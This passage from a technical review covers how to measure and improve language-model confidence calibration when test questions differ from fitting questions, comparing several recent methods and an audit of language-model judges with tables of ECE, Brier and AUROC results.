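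From these results, the developer can claim that one estimator found errors better than another on two groups of photographs held out from this dataset, and can describe how both responded to the named corruptions. If the difference appears in only one of the two final clusters, the claim should be limited to that cluster. The results don't show that the scores are robust to distribution shift in general, or that the frozen threshold will keep its error rate at another reserve. They also describe a classifier trained without three of the clusters, so retraining on all 10,000 photographs before use would produce a different classifier with different errors. The developer could check the threshold directly on a small second dataset of a few hundred labelled photographs from the first weeks at a new site.

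## Confidence in language models when the questions change

The developer of the wildlife classifier knows which photographs it learned from, but people who use a language model rarely know what was in the enormous collection of text it learned from. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) points out that this makes truly out-of-distribution inputs hard to define. To get a clear case, it trains a small model from scratch on short machine-written stories and tests it on stories with added typing errors. *Contextures* (2025) argues that a large model's pretraining set is so big that it probably covers any test example, so only the proportions of different kinds of text change between training and testing. This claim seems too strong for private documents or events after training.

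For confidence scores, the questions used to fit the estimator or calibrator matter more than the language model's training data. A history question may be familiar to the language model but new to a calibrator fitted on arithmetic. Researchers who test these scores usually call a question out-of-distribution if it comes from outside the fitting set.

### Four ways to score an answer

**Token probability.** The model writes its answer one token at a time and gives each token a probability. The usual confidence score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. Tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.71. The score partly reflects wording, because a correct answer with several natural phrasings can have a low probability for each phrasing.

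A developer can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, even when the company doesn't reveal token probabilities. The quality of these estimates varies greatly. In *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the Brier scores of 15 models on four-option questions ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

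**Agreement between samples.** The developer asks the model the same question repeatedly and measures the share of other answers that match the first, called the answer's self-consistency. Measuring it takes many generations, and it is misleading when the model repeats the same mistake.

A **trained estimator** is a second model that learns to predict whether the language model's answer is correct. It is often a probe, a small model that takes the language model's internal features as input. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) instead fine-tunes a whole language model on about 10,000 labelled answers per dataset.

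Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared all four on mathematics and general questions. These are averages over 36 combinations of model and question set, with no shift between fitting and testing:

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
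| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Estimator trained on correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Agreement ranked the answers best, while the trained estimator was the best calibrated. But the trained estimator also depends most on its fitting questions.

### Making the questions change

A developer with one dataset can simulate a change in the questions by holding out a subject or language, if the dataset records it, or by changing the mix of questions between calibration and testing. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) calibrates on equal numbers of trivia and school mathematics questions, then tests on random mixtures of the two. The questions come from two datasets, but the same procedure would work with two subjects from one dataset.

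Most studies fit a confidence estimator on one question set and test it on another. The second dataset is easier to find here than in medicine because many question sets are public, but these may be nothing like the questions a company's customers ask.

Holding out a language often changes the difficulty of the questions too. In one set of results in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), accuracy was 43.0% in German, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 24%, and 4.5% in Arabic, with an ECE of 41%. *Shared Doubt* (2026), which trains a probe in one language and applies it in others, found that calibration carried over better between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. *Zuse* (2026) reports that a new task needs its own calibration, while a new language on a known task needs less calibration. Its averages by language partly reflect the tasks, since the grammar and quiz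 questions were in the Nordic languages.

Probes give mixed results when the question set changes. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be right. These probes also worked on other sets of factual questions. But in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), almost no probe beat a simple baseline computed from the model's probabilities when the questions came from outside the training sets. These mixed results may be partly due to how much the question sets differ. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well within a domain, such as from one mathematics set to another, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics.

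### Binary agreement calibration

Zollo and colleagues wanted to use agreement between answers to estimate confidence without generating 100 answers per question. Their method, binary agreement calibration, generates two answers to each of several hundred unlabelled questions and records whether they match. One pair is too few to estimate self-consistency for a single question, but the results can be averaged over questions with similar token probabilities. If 100 questions have a token probability near 0.9 and the two answers match on 70 of them, the average self-consistency at that score is about 0.7. Isotonic regression fits the relation between token probability and self-consistency over all the scores. After that, the model answers each new question only once, and the fitted value replaces the answer's token probability.

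A second version starts by training a probe to predict whether the two answers will match, then recalibrates the probe's output on separate questions.

Neither version uses correctness labels, which limits what the method can promise. Let C be the final score, S the answer's self-consistency and Z its correctness label. Then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|$$

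Zollo and colleagues prove that the first term on the right, averaged over new questions, shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows. Nothing controls the second term, which is 0.3 if a model repeats its answer 90% of the time but is right only 60% of the time. The proof also assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, so it doesn't apply after a shift.

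They therefore tested three kinds of shift. For language, they took eight languages from PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics set, and split them into two groups in four different ways, such as Romance languages against the rest. For each split, they fitted on each group and tested on the other. The mathematics shifts were between PolyMath and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The general-question shifts were between SciQ (science), TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The table shows average ECE.

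| Shift | Token probability | Stated confidence | Agreement calibration, token probability | Agreement calibration, probe | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.135 | 0.175 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Mathematics set | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| General question set | 0.290 | 0.398 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

A developer with a single dataset could reproduce only the language result (0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities), by splitting the data by language. If the languages contain translations of the same problems, this split isolates the effect of language, but it is a mild test because the content stays familiar.

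The gain almost disappeared when the shift was between the two mathematics sets. Without a shift, the probe version had an ECE of 0.046 on mathematics, about half its ECE with the shift. Recalibrated token probabilities did worse than raw ones, probably because the same token probability corresponds to a different level of agreement in each set.

Taking 100 samples involves no fitting that a change of questions could upset. The method's ECE on general questions was 0.141 in these tests and 0.144 in the ordinary ones. The remaining error is mostly the difference between how much the samples agree and how often they are right.

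A developer can often avoid the shift by refitting the calibrator on new data. The method needs no correctness labels, so the developer only has to generate two answers to each of a few hundred new questions.

### CALIBER

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model itself to state better confidence estimates. The model gives one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. During training, it attempts each problem several times and receives a reward of $1-(p-t)^2$ for each stated confidence $p$, where $t$ is the target, plus a reward for a correct answer.

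If six of eight attempts at a problem are right, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 in all eight, because before reasoning the model can only judge its chances. The target for the second confidence is 1 in the six right attempts and 0 in the other two.

Finlay and colleagues trained on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers (BigMathDigits). They then tested the final stated confidence on held-out problems and on three other sets: TriviaQA, GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models nearly always get wrong). The last column gives the Brier score from using the accuracy on each set as the confidence for every question in it. No developer would know that accuracy in advance.

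| Test set, 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE of the seven training methods on every set in this table. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.296, compared with 0.464 for the next best method and 0.789 for training for correct answers alone. Its confidence there was still much too high, averaging about one in three when only 5% of its answers were correct. On GPQA, its scores were slightly less useful than the constant.

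ECE rises steadily as accuracy falls, but difficulty does not explain all of the variation in ECE. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, had nearly the same accuracy on GPQA (58.0%) and TriviaQA (57.0%), but its ECE was 0.025 on GPQA and 0.111 on TriviaQA.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the targets, so that the first confidence learned from the single attempt and the second from the average. On BigMathDigits, swapped targets gave the smaller model a slightly better ECE than matched ones (0.024 against 0.028) but a slightly worse AUROC (0.790 against 0.806). On other questions, swapped targets gave a clearly worse ECE, at 0.128 against 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.529 against 0.296 on SimpleQA. A developer who tested the smaller model only on mathematics would have missed the calibration advantage of matched targets.

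They chose which saved version of each model to use based on its results on the BigMathDigits test problems, so the figures for that set are probably a little too favorable. They did not use the other three sets to make this choice.

### CALM and EUA-Cal

Two other methods aim to reduce overconfidence during fine-tuning. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a temperature fitted on one set of questions often fails on another. Its method, CALM, optimises on two levels. The lower level trains the model on its usual task, with logits adjusted by a separate scale and offset for each token in the vocabulary. The upper level chooses those scales and offsets to make the model's predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible. Spreading the predictions needs no labels, and the lower level is meant to keep the model from becoming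 uncertain about everything.

They trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and tested on 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CALM | Change in accuracy with CALM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | −2.35 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | +0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | −0.75 |
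| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | −8.20 |

The temperature made calibration worse for two of the four models, much as it did for image classifiers on Office-Home. CALM improved all four, but Mistral, which improved the most, lost more than 8 points of accuracy. When Jin and colleagues fit on the same kind of multiple-choice questions as they tested on, plain temperature scaling beat CALM on every model, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.175 on Llama-3.1.

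Going from Alpaca to multiple-choice questions changes both the topic and the answer format. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a second test, going from PopQA to TriviaQA, which both use short free-form answers. The mean calibration error was 0.067 for CALM and 0.085 for the original models. This improvement is much smaller than in the first test, though the two tests measure calibration error differently.

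EUA-Cal, the method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, relies on the observation that the best-calibrated model often appears early in fine-tuning, before confidence climbs. It saves that early model, then continues training with two penalties. One keeps predictions close to the early model's, and the other keeps them close to predictions based on how near each example is to the early model's average features for each class.

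The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, and tested it on ARC-Challenge, SciQ and CommonsenseQA. All four sets are multiple-choice. In other runs, they fine-tuned directly on ARC-Challenge and SciQ, and comparing these runs with the ARC-Easy run shows how much harm the change of questions did. The figures are ECE in percent.

| Fine-tuned on → tested on | Ordinary fine-tuning | EUA-Cal |
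|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge → ARC-Challenge | 17.24 | 3.60 |
| ARC-Easy → ARC-Challenge | 18.25 | 9.25 |
| SciQ → SciQ | 6.42 | 2.19 |
| ARC-Easy → SciQ | 6.72 | 2.50 |
| ARC-Easy → CommonsenseQA | 25.42 | 12.48 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model was almost as badly calibrated on ARC-Challenge when trained on that dataset as when trained on a different one. The high ECE there comes mainly from hard questions and overconfident training, and very little of it comes from the shift. EUA-Cal removed most of the calibration error when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but only about half when they didn't. It still cut ECE by roughly half or more on all three unfamiliar datasets.

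### An audit of language-model judges

A language-model judge estimates confidence in another model's answer. It reads the question, the answer and a reference answer, then states the probability that the answer is correct. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, from September 2026, examines when a calibrator fitted to such a judge on one task will work on another. It covers 13 judges and eight tasks, including school mathematics, reading questions, summaries and code. For each task, the judges graded 40 answers from each answering model.

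Similar accuracy on an old and a new task doesn't make it safe to reuse a calibrator, as a small example from the audit shows. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75, and the scores are perfectly calibrated on the old task. On one new task, the scores are still perfectly calibrated. On another, answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on all three tasks, but the calibration error is 0 on the first new task and 0.5 on the second.

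A drop in accuracy can still be a warning of poor calibration, because the calibration error on a task is at least the difference between its accuracy and its mean confidence score. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and the mean score falls only from 80% to 75%, the calibration error is at least 15 percentage points. If the mean score also fell to 60%, this minimum would be zero, though the actual error could be larger.

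In the experiments, the gap was a poor predictor of how much recalibrating changed the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. The judge's raw Brier score on 16 labelled answers from the new task predicted its error there more reliably.

Reweighting the old task to resemble the new one again assumes covariate shift, where the relation between input and correctness stays the same, and that the new inputs lie within the support of the old data. An unchanged relation is fairly plausible when the input includes the question, the answer and the reference, although the tasks also use different grading rules. But the support condition failed when the audit represented each question by its words and word pairs. With that representation, a classifier could usually tell the questions of two tasks apart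 perfectly.

Reweighting left the mean Brier score unchanged at 0.362. The classifier found all the old questions about equally unlike the new ones, so their weights were nearly equal after rescaling. Nearly equal weights also produce a high effective sample size (the median was 23.9 out of 24), which could easily have hidden the problem. On artificial shifts with good overlap, the same code lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256.

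The audit also turns the lower bound into a formal test that rejects a calibrator when its error on the new task must exceed a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10, the test detected none of the harmful transfers with 256 labelled answers per task and 13% with 1,024. Passing the test doesn't show that a calibrator works, since the test can only reject.

Using labels for recalibration was more useful. The next table shows how often each calibrator worsened the Brier score compared with the judge's original scores. Platt scaling fits a scale and an offset, while temperature scaling fits only a scale.

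| Calibrator | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 answers from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The paper's summary compares 34% with 9%, but those figures come from different calibrators as well as different data. With temperature scaling in both cases, a temperature fitted on all the other tasks together lowered the Brier score by 0.163, and one fitted on 16 new labels lowered it by 0.171, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer whose one dataset spans many subjects could also try fitting a single temperature on all of them together.

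Forty answers per task is very few, and 12 of the 13 judges are small models. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave better raw scores, and Platt scaling fitted on another task made its scores worse on average.

### Difficulty, format and contamination

A change in difficulty may often harm calibration more than a change in topic. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fitted estimators on one of eight benchmarks and tested them on the others. Transfer between HLE, a set of extremely hard exam questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, gave an ECE of 0.71 in one direction and 0.45 in the other. Transfer between MMLU-Pro and the mathematics set MATH500 gave an ECE of only about 0.07 in both directions, despite the change of subject and format.

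Confidence scores can also fail to rank correct answers above incorrect ones when questions are very hard. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5 on difficult biomedical questions, which recalibration cannot improve if it preserves the order of the scores.

Answer format affects both accuracy and grading. A model that guesses gets about a quarter of four-option questions right but almost no free-form ones. In the CALIBER tests, a program checked the chosen letter on GPQA, while another language model graded the answers on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Some of the apparent change in confidence could therefore come from the grader. The PopQA to TriviaQA test and the ARC-Easy tests avoid most of these problems by keeping the format fixed.

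Contamination occurs when the test questions were in the pretraining data. If a model has memorised half of a benchmark and gets 60% of the other half right, a calibrator that can't distinguish the halves gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. That is 20 points too high on new questions, even if they match the benchmark in subject, format and difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can also look robust because the supposedly new benchmark resembles its pretraining data. To avoid contamination, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote their 200 questions by hand and keep them private.

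None of the five main studies (binary agreement calibration, CALIBER, CALM, EUA-Cal and the audit of judges) created its distribution shift by clustering questions. Jin and colleagues use clusters only to group answers to the same question that mean the same thing. It is therefore still unknown whether splitting one question set by cluster predicts how confidence scores will behave on another set.

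Clustering the questions in the dataset could help to separate the confounds, because all the questions would share a format and a grader. The developer could embed the questions with a separate model, hold out whole clusters and fit the calibrator on the rest. If the model gets 80% of the familiar questions right and 50% of the held-out ones, the developer can also sample the familiar questions so that 50% of the answers are right. A similar ECE on this sample and the held-out clusters would suggest that the higher error rate is enough to explain the loss of calibration. A much higher ECE on the held-out clusters would suggest that something about the questions themselves contributes to it.
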